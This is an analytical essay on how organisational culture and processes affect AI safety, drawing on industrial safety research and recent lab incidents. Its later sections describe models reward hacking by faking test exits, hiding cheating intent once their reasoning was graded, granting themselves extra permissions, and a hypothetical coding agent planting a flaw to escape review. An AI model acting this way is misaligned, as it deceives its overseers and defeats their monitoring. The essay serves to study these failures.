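Studies of other industries have found links of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Beus and co-authors (2010) found an average correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its injury rate across 11 studies. Christian and co-authors (2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between safety climate and safety outcomes across six studies. Clarke (2006) found a link to accidents of 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back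 at accidents, and 0.35 in six that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 6% for −0.24 and 15% for −0.39. If safety climate and injury rates both follow a bell curve and their correlation is −0.24, about 58 of every 100 workplaces with below-average climates would have above-average injury rates, compared with about 42 of every 100 with above-average climates. With the nuclear plants' correlation of −0.37 for shutdowns in 2010, the numbers would be roughly 62 and 38.

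A regulator with too few inspectors could use this information to decide which plants to inspect first, but it could not conclude from a good score that a particular plant was safe, because there would be too many exceptions.

The figures could also understate the importance of culture. American nuclear plants share a regulator, an industry body and much of their training, so perhaps none has a terrible culture. AI companies have fewer rules in common, and their cultures may differ more. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and with six companies even a correlation of 0.8 would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

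The nuclear study gives modest support to the dependence claim, since plants doing similar work under the same rules had different records, and staff opinions partly predicted which plants did better. It does not test the scaling claim, because it did not compare more and less powerful technologies.

### Causes, injuries and disasters

Even a strong correlation would not show how much risk a company could remove by improving its culture. Causation can run the other way, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt, or who have spent months dealing with breakdowns, will probably think less of how their employer treats safety. A plant's age or budget could also affect both morale and the number of faults. Morrow and colleagues surveyed each plant only once and say that their study cannot establish a cause.

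Studies that follow workplaces over time help a little in showing whether safety climate affects accidents or accidents affect climate. Clarke's figure was higher for studies that measured climate first, which suggests that the link is not only due to accidents lowering climate scores afterwards, although there were only six such studies. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which a group's safety climate predicted its members' motivation to work safely, which then influenced their behaviour. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate did not predict accidents directly. Zohar found that the safety climate of groups in one manufacturing company predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Mearns and colleagues studied only 13 offshore oil and gas installations, too few for a clear answer.

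The correlations between safety climate and safe behaviour, which run from 0.43 to 0.61, are among the most impressive figures but also the least trustworthy, because workers reported their own behaviour. A worker who wants to please the boss, or is in a good mood, may answer favourably about both the climate and their own behaviour.

The greatest difficulty is that disasters are too rare to count, so researchers use smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, and assume that these have similar causes. This assumption looks doubtful for injuries. At the nuclear plants, staff injuries were the only measure that had no significant correlation with the overall culture score in either year. A company could become good at preventing falls without making a reactor any less likely to melt down. Similarly, an AI company might reduce the number of rude or false answers its models give without learning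 anything about the chance of a catastrophe.

### Two surveys taken just before accidents

Two accidents allow a more direct test because somebody had surveyed the staff shortly beforehand. On 28 November 2004, the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well at Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Gas surrounded the platform but did not catch fire (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Helicopters evacuated most of the people aboard. About 35 stayed, broke several safety rules to restore the main power, and pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until the flow stopped. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame the conditions that led to the blowout on a business culture that had made safety-critical work part of its drive for performance.

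In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey of the platform's staff with two investigations of the blowout. The survey had not revealed the weaknesses that the investigators found. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, it had even given a favourable picture of things that the investigators later criticised.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a similar opportunity in 2013. They surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in September, and in October one of its helicopters hit a lamp post with its rotor blades while taxiing. To avoid the vagueness of ordinary rating scales, they asked people to read five descriptions of a workplace for each of 28 topics and choose the one most like their own. Each description matched a step of the ladder, and the five appeared in random order. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied.

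The replies described a fairly mature culture, in which people spoke openly and learned from past accidents. But the accident investigators found that the co-pilot had noticed the post and had not mentioned it. The crew had also departed from the standard radio calls and made a turn without clearance. Three years earlier, another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing. The squadron's members had counted the freedom to use their own judgement as a strength, but it looked to the investigators like part of the cause.

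These cases show that an organisation can score well and still have serious weaknesses. They do not support the suggestion in the helicopter study's title that good scores predict accidents. Each case is a single accident, and the researchers could not compare it with similar platforms or squadrons that had high scores and no accident, or low scores and several. Accident investigators also look for faults, so their reports will usually be less favourable than a survey. In the helicopter case, the researchers themselves assigned each of the investigators' findings to a step of the ladder. If the true correlation between scores and accidents were about −0.3, we would still expect a few accidents at places with good scores.

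The cases of Snorre A and the helicopter squadron give an outsider good reason to distrust a favourable survey. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists safety culture among the things auditors should assess periodically. Auditors who relied on questionnaires might have approved the safety culture in both cases.

### Blaming culture after the event

Investigators have found cultural weaknesses behind many disasters, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) called the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture an important contributing factor. These findings may be correct, but they are open to Perrow's objection that nobody checks how many organisations have the same faults but no accidents.

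Silbey describes how the phrase "safety culture" helped the chemical industry after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. An industry spokesman suggested that Americans had a sense of safety that other countries might not share. This explanation made the accident seem foreign and drew attention away from the company. Eight months after the Bhopal leak, a similar accident happened at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Government inspectors had earlier found that plant in good order, but after the accident they listed hundreds of long-standing violations.

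Silbey thinks this is a general danger. People who talk about safety culture often treat it as a matter of workers' attitudes, so responsibility falls on those with the least authority. They then overlook conflicts over money and power, as well as the possibility of giving up an especially dangerous technology. Silbey's example is the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which killed 35 people. The inquiry recommended better recruitment and training of workers and an end to excessive overtime. The example is not entirely convincing, because managers decide how much overtime people work.

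Silbey also connects the idea to politics. The number of articles mentioning safety culture rose from 570 in the 1990s to more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. This followed decades in which the United States had weakened regulation, trade unions and the right to sue, all of which had given companies reasons to prevent accidents. Silbey does not claim that one trend caused the other, and the timing alone would be weak evidence that it did.

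The nuclear results support part of this criticism. Workers' sense of personal responsibility predicted very little, while their opinion of management's commitment to safety was among the better predictors. But the results also show that survey questions about culture can be about managers and do not have to blame workers.

In Norway, investigators of petroleum accidents have used "poor culture" to explain why workers broke rules. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that this explanation can end the search for causes too early. It may also have encouraged companies to enforce their rules more strictly instead of asking why people found them hard to follow.

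The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that an organisation's structure creates its culture. If safety specialists report to the manager whose project they may need to delay, they will learn to raise fewer objections. Having them report separately to top management, and changing what managers earn bonuses for, may change attitudes more than a campaign aimed at attitudes would. On this view, a poor survey score is a symptom of how the organisation is structured. The available correlations cannot show whether Hopkins is right, since structure and culture usually vary together. But the IAEA's original account already included independent safety units and adequate staffing, so the two ideas partly overlap.

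### Permission to object and power to stop

Culture can still matter even if safety depends largely on an organisation's structure. *Unsafe at any AUC* calls culture a "permitting frame", which can allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. Training can help teams get past barriers of rank, but whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

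The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch could object and did, and their managers listened for part of an evening. But no rule or authority made their objection decisive. *Unsafe at any AUC* calls this a limit case because it shows that a culture that allows dissent is necessary but not sufficient.

Silicon Valley Bank had a different problem. Its risk department found a danger, but the bank did not take less risk in response. The department ran a test which showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the value of the bank's bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

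Appointing an official critic may not solve this either. In experiments, devil's advocates have little effect if their colleagues know they are only playing a part. *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a serious fault in a model's training the day before its release. In a good culture, the engineer will report it and colleagues will take the report seriously. They may then spend the evening arguing about whether the fault is serious enough to delay the release, while customers wait and a competitor is about to release its own model. If the company had decided months earlier that this kind of fault stops a release, and had given someone the power to enforce that decision, the engineer would not have to win the argument.

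## Why the safety of an AI system is said to depend on organisations

An engineer's power to stop a release matters only if the model might really be dangerous and nothing else would catch the fault. The dependence claim therefore needs more than examples of good and bad management. Its supporters rarely set it out formally, but it rests on four premises:

1. No known method guarantees a safe model, so developers have to rely on many separate judgements.
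2. Evidence about a model is only as good as the process that produced it.
3. A warning reduces risk only if somebody has the authority and the will to act on it.
4. No later check fully makes up for bad judgements, poor evidence or ignored warnings.

### No method guarantees a safe model

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, had a flaw that nobody noticed until researchers deliberately attacked the program. Amateurs who learned to exploit the flaw could then beat KataGo consistently. More games against ordinary opponents would probably not have exposed the flaw.

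General-purpose models are harder to test than Go programs because people can ask them to do almost anything. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can show such a system to be safe in general. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind regard alignment as unsolved. They think that current training methods might turn out to be largely sufficient, or that it might be impossible to effectively supervise a system with superhuman abilities.

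Without a guarantee of safety, staff have to use their judgement. For example, a company may want to know whether its model could "meaningfully" increase the harm an amateur could do with a biological weapon. Shah and colleagues point out that somebody must decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons to consider. The company cannot ask amateurs to build a weapon, so it may test whether the model helps them answer multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. It also cannot run its tests constantly, so staff choose a safety margin, which is sometimes just a number of months. A cautious company and a hasty one could run the same test and reach different decisions.

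The main objection is that a guarantee is too high a standard. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand, but most bridges do. If alignment turns out to be easy, even a fairly careless company might produce well-behaved models.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. A system that reliably does what people want may also do it for people who want to cause harm. Solving alignment would remove some of the judgements a company has to make, but the company would still have to decide whom to trust with the model.

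### Evidence is only as good as the process behind it

OpenAI tested whether people could find information about biological threats more easily with a language model than with the internet alone. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) thought this comparison improved on earlier studies. But making a weapon also takes a laboratory, equipment and materials, and OpenAI had not tested whether AI could help someone obtain them.

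Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have little reason to run more demanding tests of this kind, because a company that found a way to misuse its model and could not prevent that misuse would have to admit it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product. They therefore want outsiders to lead such tests, though they warn that outside groups may also have biases.

Companies increasingly present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the safety cases proposed for frontier models mostly show that a developer tested a finished model and found no serious problem. In aerospace, engineers also have to show that they made careful decisions throughout the design. Without that evidence, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used merely to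 approve what the company has already decided to do.

Independent checks also seem to be rare in research. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot in which one person classified the papers, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

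A reader's comment on the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* contains a good objection to this premise. A car's metal rod that meets a safety standard would be just as strong if the standard did not exist, although using it would be less wise. A careful process therefore seems to change how confident people can be in an object's safety, not how safe it is.

This is true of a single finished rod. But a manufacturer has many rods, and although inspection can't mend a cracked one, it can keep it out of the car. An AI company can similarly use its tests to decide whether to release a model or train it again. Its staff also design the training, so poor habits can damage both the model and the evidence about it. The error that gave Anthropic's scoring code access to the chain of thought could have done both.

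### Somebody must be able and willing to act

Researchers at Meta found that Instagram's algorithms had significant effects on the mental health of teenage girls. Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company had systematically ignored such findings. The company already had the results, so better research would not have solved this problem.

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors, discusses this case and argues that AI development has similar hazards. Safety reviewers often have no veto, and companies reward staff for releasing products and attracting users. A voluntary test achieves little if leaders routinely release products that fail it.

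One objection is that a company's decision to stop may not matter if another company carries on. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes an extreme version of this view in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he attributes his pessimism mainly to technical difficulties. He says that even if the social situation were much better, a few well-coordinated projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone a few months or years later.

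Yudkowsky's explanation is partly about other developers, so it does not separate technical problems from social ones as clearly as he suggests. It also concerns the fate of the world, whereas the dependence claim concerns the safety of a particular system. A company that withdraws a dangerous model prevents the harm that model would have done, even if it cannot stop its competitors.

### Later checks do not fully replace earlier ones

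In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman whom its automated driving system had failed to recognise. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Uber relied on the driver to make up for the software's faults, although research since the 1980s had suggested that people are bad at this. People who monitor an automated system without actively controlling it tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the driver as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

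Shah and colleagues offer a more promising kind of backup. Their first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that has the right goals. In the second, the company assumes that this has failed and treats the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Better AI could also improve the monitoring.

Several imperfect checks can work very well together if they fail independently. Engineers often picture them as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that rarely line up. Kroll and his co-authors reject this picture because it treats failures as random. It does not fit common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several checks at once. Sagan found such failures in the nuclear arsenal.

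An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the company is badly rushed for a tenth of the time. During a rush each check misses 55% of faults, and at other times only 5%. Each check still misses 10% on average, but the chance that all three miss a fault is now

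0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.7%.

This is about 17 times as high as before. The extra checks still help a great deal, since one check alone would miss 10% of faults. But how much they help depends on whether the company protects them from the same haste that caused the fault.

### Accidents without an enemy or a rival

People who accept these four premises still disagree about which organisational failures matter most. In one version of the argument, accidents inside organisations are a separate danger from malicious users, races between companies, and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

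Serious accidents can happen without competitive pressure. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and the laboratory was not competing for customers. The space shuttle Challenger exploded when the space race was largely over, and the Chernobyl disaster happened at a state-run power plant.

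Something similar has happened in AI on a much smaller scale. Researchers at OpenAI were tidying up code when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model, so the training encouraged what it should have discouraged. Overnight the model learned to produce sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. The failure involved no attacker and no hidden plan by the model.

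In this version of the argument, an organisation must also know which work makes AI safer. Training a model to satisfy its users can make it less offensive, but also better at reasoning and writing code, and therefore more dangerous if misused. A company might sincerely count this training as safety work while increasing the total risk. To find out whether it was doing so, it would have to measure both safety and capability.

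An organisation can be under pressure without having a competitor, so the historical examples are weaker than they first appear. *Unsafe at any AUC* reports that the operators at Chernobyl had to delay a safety test until late at night because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their production quotas. The late shift did not recognise the danger this created. AI companies might likewise still rush even if they stopped competing with each other.

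### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky (2022) sets much stricter requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which describes what an organisation would need before he trusted it to build AGI. He wrote it in 2017, so its judgements of particular companies are old. The table gives his six dimensions and the standard he considers adequate for each.

| Dimension | Purpose | Adequate standard |
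|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Keep control of the AI with people who understand the danger | The whole board understands how difficult alignment is, and would let technical leaders prepare to erase the AI in case the board tried to publish it |
| Research closure | Keep dangerous code and ideas secret | All staff accept the need for secrecy and see only the information they need |
| Operational security | Prevent theft | Even a major government could not steal the AI unnoticed without an unusual effort |
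| Common good commitment | Use the AI for everyone's benefit | Leaders commit themselves to humanity's long-term good, show real moral humility and put avoiding catastrophe first |
| Alignment mindset | Foresee how alignment could fail | A technical leader can invent new safety methods and has almost unlimited influence, while all staff expect the work to be very hard and dangerous |
| Resources | Stay ahead of less careful projects | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

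Yudkowsky also describes weaker standards, such as "token" security, which a project has if strangers cannot wander through the building. When two projects merge, he gives the merged project the lower of their two scores, because carefully vetting one team provides little protection if unvetted people can enter the same building.

The emphasis on secrecy comes from Yudkowsky's prediction that, for at least a year, a project would have an AGI but could not yet use it safely to stop others from building a dangerous one. He thought anyone who stole the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world, so the project would need strong security and a long lead. Someone who expects danger to develop more gradually has less reason to demand either.

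Yudkowsky considers the alignment mindset the hardest requirement to meet, because people who lack it cannot easily recognise who has it. In 2017 he thought a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares to judge this, though he did not rule out a project led by the researcher Paul Christiano. Outsiders would therefore find the standard difficult to apply. Secrecy makes it harder still, because independent reviewers need access to the work they are checking.

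### Safety as a property of the whole system

Researchers who follow Nancy Leveson's work on system safety put less emphasis on finding exceptional leaders. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI in public services and infrastructure. It defines an AI system to include the people and institutions around the software. Safety is an *emergent property* of this larger system, meaning that it comes from how the parts work together and inspecting one part alone cannot establish it.

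The International AI Safety Report, a major review of research on AI risks, instead defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), also by Dobbe, criticises that definition for concentrating on the model. A model's output may become harmful only when a person relies on it or another computer system acts on it.

An American healthcare program used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were and who needed extra care. Black patients had less money spent on them than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still treated Black patients unfairly. The developers had been concerned about bias but had not realised that using costs to measure illness would cause it.

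Kroll and his co-authors draw on this tradition, including work by Deborah Raji and Dobbe, to argue that AI safety depends on social and organisational factors as much as safety in older industries does. But they reject discussion of AI as a disaster in itself, or of existential risks from hypothetical future systems. They think such discussion distracts from how accidents happen in real systems, and that many people who worry about AGI have ignored the lessons of safety science.

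A person can therefore believe that organisations determine how safe AI is without believing that AI might destroy humanity. But Kroll and his co-authors mainly object to where researchers direct their attention, and their objection does not show that future systems will be harmless. Safety engineers often have to consider accidents that have not happened yet, and they could also use system safety to study more capable AI.

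### When the danger lies outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example of misuse. A phishing email, which tempts someone to open a harmful link, can look exactly like a normal message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model does not see. To avoid ever helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails.

Some conclude that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it, so most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email providers, for example, can scan messages and block dangerous links, whoever or whatever wrote them. Even a very well-run developer could not protect the customers of an email provider that did this carelessly. On this view, much of a model's safety depends on the organisations that use it or deal with its output, rather than on the company that trains it.

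The developer can still look for suspicious patterns in an account's requests, which is easier than judging each request separately. It can also let outsiders test what attackers may soon be able to do, so that other organisations have time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and reward hacking. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others outside it, so blanket statements are unhelpful. The disagreement is fairly small, since Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use in training models to refuse harmful requests.

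Their argument needs some adjustment for today's agents. An agent that runs an entire phishing campaign would also build the harmful web page, so it would have much more of the missing context, although an attacker could still divide the work among several agents to hide its purpose. When an AI company uses its own agents to write code or train new models, the developer and the user are the same organisation, so safety depends on that organisation in either role.

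### Google DeepMind's division of risks

Shah and colleagues give organisational problems a smaller place in their plan. They divide the risks from AI into four areas according to the kind of defence each requires:

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm.
- *Misalignment*: an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
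- *Structural risks*: harm comes from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues' plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes partly because no adversary is trying to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well as it does for human mistakes, which very rarely cause severe harm. They admit that such harm is rare partly because they count harm as severe only if it significantly damages humanity. They add that defences against deliberate attacks should stop many mistakes too, and that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, which other researchers are already trying to remedy by making AI more capable.

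A mistake could still cause severe harm if an AI scientist invented a dangerous technology without understanding the danger, or if military competition led a country to use AI where the stakes are extreme.

These are mistakes by the AI system, not by the company that made it. Shah and colleagues list incentives and culture as causes of structural risks, which they leave out because a developer cannot easily fix them alone. They do not claim that organisational errors are rare or harmless, and they describe technical solutions as only half of the picture, with governance as the other half.

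Even so, their reason for worrying less about mistakes depends on organisations behaving well. They expect safety engineering to control the risk if people keep applying it to AI. A company that skips tests to meet a deadline would not get this protection.

Misalignment is also hard to separate from organisational error. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it causes harm for reasons within the model or its training that its designers would not endorse. Those reasons include incorrect training data and faulty rewards. OpenAI's model with the reversed reward therefore fits their definition, although the cause was a simple human coding error.

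In their imaginary example, a company rewards a coding agent according to how many of its changes go into use. The agent learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers feel confident, they give it more permissions and supervise it less. It then inserts a weakness that lets it avoid review altogether. The agent is misaligned, but people also contributed to the failure by choosing the reward and relaxing the supervision.

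Shah and colleagues say that examining a model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned on specific inputs, whereas assessing other risks requires knowing how people use it. Even if this is true, the organisation could still matter for preventing misalignment, just as a blood test can reveal lead poisoning but someone has to find the lead pipes to prevent the next case.

Some misalignment may not result from an organisational error. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns an unintended goal that fits its training as well as the intended one, and the difference appears only in a new situation. A company could follow the best available advice and still produce such a model. Better technical methods are the obvious remedy, and they might help even a badly run company. But they would not correct a reward that somebody had reversed by mistake, and a more effective training method would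 teach the wrong behaviour more thoroughly.

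## How developers' habits enter a model through training

The reversed reward at OpenAI changed a model overnight, and the mistake was obvious because the model wrote explicit text. Most training errors are harder to spot. Companies train frontier models in many environments, and faults in some of them can change a model in ways that staff discover months later or never.

### From a faulty environment to a trait

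An engineer might build an environment in which the model has to repair a program. The scoring code runs tests on the program and gives a reward if the test software reports success. The engineer has dozens more environments to finish and doesn't check whether the model could get the reward without repairing anything. The model could do this by making the program stop early with the right exit code, because the scoring code treats that the same as passing the tests.

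The model attempts tasks like this thousands of times. At first it may hardly ever stop the program early, but the attempts in which it does earn full marks because the engineer didn't check for this, so training makes them more common. By the end of training, the model may stop the program early almost every time.

How far the habit spreads depends on what the model has learned. It may have learned only this trick, which it uses when a customer's program has the same weakness. Anthropic calls this *direct misalignment*. In *emergent misalignment*, training rewards one kind of misbehaviour and the model also starts to misbehave in other ways. A model might also learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that, which OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*. Unfinished versions of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader will reward. A reward-seeking model might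 look well behaved under a careful grader and do harmful things under a careless one.

Later models can pick up the habit too. Companies often start training a new model by having it imitate transcripts from older ones. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, that it started the model off with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview also learned from earlier models' transcripts. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An error can therefore keep affecting new models after developers have fixed it.

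Several checks can catch the engineer's mistake before it affects the finished model. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined its environments for loopholes and fixed numerous faults. It knows that this process missed some, but has not measured how many. Anthropic also monitors the training itself. It tested a main part of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks, and the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The monitor missed, among others, a trick in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it.

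The checks can also fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 and learned in private correspondence that a scan meant to find environments that might encourage power-seeking had not run on 4% of environments. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's staff then did a basic manual check of the unscanned environments, which removed much of the concern. For Mythos Preview, the scan failed on only 0.3% of environments. But an early version of Mythos Preview was the judge in that scan, so the scan could have missed problems that the model couldn't recognise.

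A loophole can also affect many tasks. In a frontier training run that OpenAI described in 2025, the model found two reward hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments.

A company may see a warning during training without knowing what it means. While Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, its monitors showed some reward hacking, but staff could not tell how this would carry over to real work. Once employees began to use the model, it sometimes took reckless steps to get round obstacles, such as giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic thinks this happened mainly because its training had not covered such situations, and that faulty training environments may have contributed. It responded by adding training environments that penalise this behaviour. In some, the transcript begins after the model has done something wrong, and the model has to admit it and avoid making things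 worse.

### Why grading the reasoning is risky

The most instructive training errors so far concern the chain of thought. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it cannot repair a program and will fake the test result, then does so. A grader that reads this will probably give a low score, so training rewards the model for either giving up the trick or using it without writing about it. If the trick still passes the tests, hiding it may be easier to learn than giving it up. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for thoughts about cheating, and it often went on cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

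If training has rewarded a model for innocent-looking reasoning, the immediate harm is that such reasoning gives the company weaker evidence that the model is innocent. Anthropic compares its monitoring to a test set in machine learning, a group of questions that developers keep out of training so that good results are meaningful.

Grading the chain of thought would not make it worthless, because models still need to write out their reasoning to solve many hard problems. Redwood Research thinks that grading mostly reduces how much a model writes when it has no need to, and does less to improve its ability to think without writing. A complicated plot would probably still leave traces in the written reasoning, though a simple bad intention might not.

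### Three lapses at Anthropic

When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025, it exposed the model's chain of thought to grading, apparently because the company had never settled whether it wanted to avoid this. The confusion came to light only when METR asked about it while reviewing Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic says the work on that report supported changes to its training that were intended to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. That December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

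Anthropic now had a clear policy, but its software did not always implement it. In February 2026 the company reported that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward for Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. A disproportionate share of these episodes came in the later parts of training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

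Two months later, Anthropic disclosed the much larger error in about 8% of the episodes for Mythos Preview. It affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology and mathematics. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The February system card had therefore reported only the smaller of the two errors in Opus 4.6, presumably because nobody had found the larger one yet.

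Anthropic does not know how much the larger error changed its models. It may have changed nothing in many of the affected tasks, because code that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model's reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning also reached *preference models*, which are AI models that score the quality of responses, and these could well give a lower score to a response whose reasoning mentioned cheating.

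In one test, Anthropic asked models to carry out a harmful side task in secret while doing ordinary work. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. This drop would be expected if the newer model had learned to hide its reasons. Anthropic suggests that the newer models might instead be imitating the reasoning of older ones whose training may have penalised unwanted content directly. Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments with this test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at it than reported.

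Mythos Preview presents a similar puzzle. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the model's internal workings indicated that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Nobody has shown that the grading error caused this. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models do write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because they do not separate their private reasoning sharply from their answers, rather than because of the error. Without that separation, he suggests, training that improves the answers also tidies up the reasoning.

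Redwood Research was more troubled by the repetition than by any one mistake. It argued that Anthropic, after finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6, should have changed its process so that the same kind of exposure could not happen again. It guessed that nobody was responsible for checking every team's environments, which would explain the repetition. It also estimated that prevention would have taken a couple of person-weeks, and that one person could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours. All of this is speculation by outsiders, and engineers who knew Anthropic's systems might have given much higher figures. But even if the estimates were ten times too low, the effort would have been small for a company of Anthropic's size.

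### What a hundred checks would find

Redwood Research suggested that somebody could have caught the larger error by reading exactly what the scoring code received in 100 randomly chosen cases. If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes and someone checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one faulty episode is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With the 8% fault and 100 checks, this gives

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

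With a fault in 0.01% of episodes, like the smaller error in Opus 4.6, it gives

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

An inspector would need 36 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the error in the first case, and about 30,000 in the second. An afternoon of reading would almost certainly have exposed only the larger error.

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws episodes at random from the whole of training and recognises the fault whenever it appears. An inspector who looked only at programming tasks would never have found an error confined to other kinds of work. One who overlooked nine out of ten faulty episodes would have had only a 55% chance of catching the fault that affected 8% of episodes. One who did not know that the scoring code should not see the reasoning would have had no reason to report that it did. Anthropic's staff had not agreed on that policy at the time of Opus 4, so no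 amount of sampling might have been enough to get the fault reported.

A company also may not have a representative set of episodes to sample until it has run the full training, so random sampling was better suited to protecting Mythos Preview than to protecting the first model with the error.

To find rare faults, an inspector who knows where they are likely or would do the most harm can look there first. Suppose that requests for reports on misuse made up 0.1% of all training episodes and that a tenth of these were faulty. The fault would affect only 0.01% of all episodes, but 100 checks within this group would find it more than 99.9% of the time. Engineers can also automate the search. Redwood Research proposed changing only the model's reasoning in an episode and then checking whether the score changes. A computer could repeat this on far more episodes than anyone could read.

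### The same mistake at OpenAI

Later in 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of error automatically and ran it on its past training. The company found that AI graders had been able to read the chain of thought in some of the training for recent models. These graders had scored about 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models.

OpenAI investigated whether this had done any harm. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. It also scored how well an observer can monitor a model through its reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, OpenAI repeated the training and again saw no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments,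 OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose. Nearly all of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the accidents had, and they did not change the features of the reasoning that researchers examined.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outsiders before publishing them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the company. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

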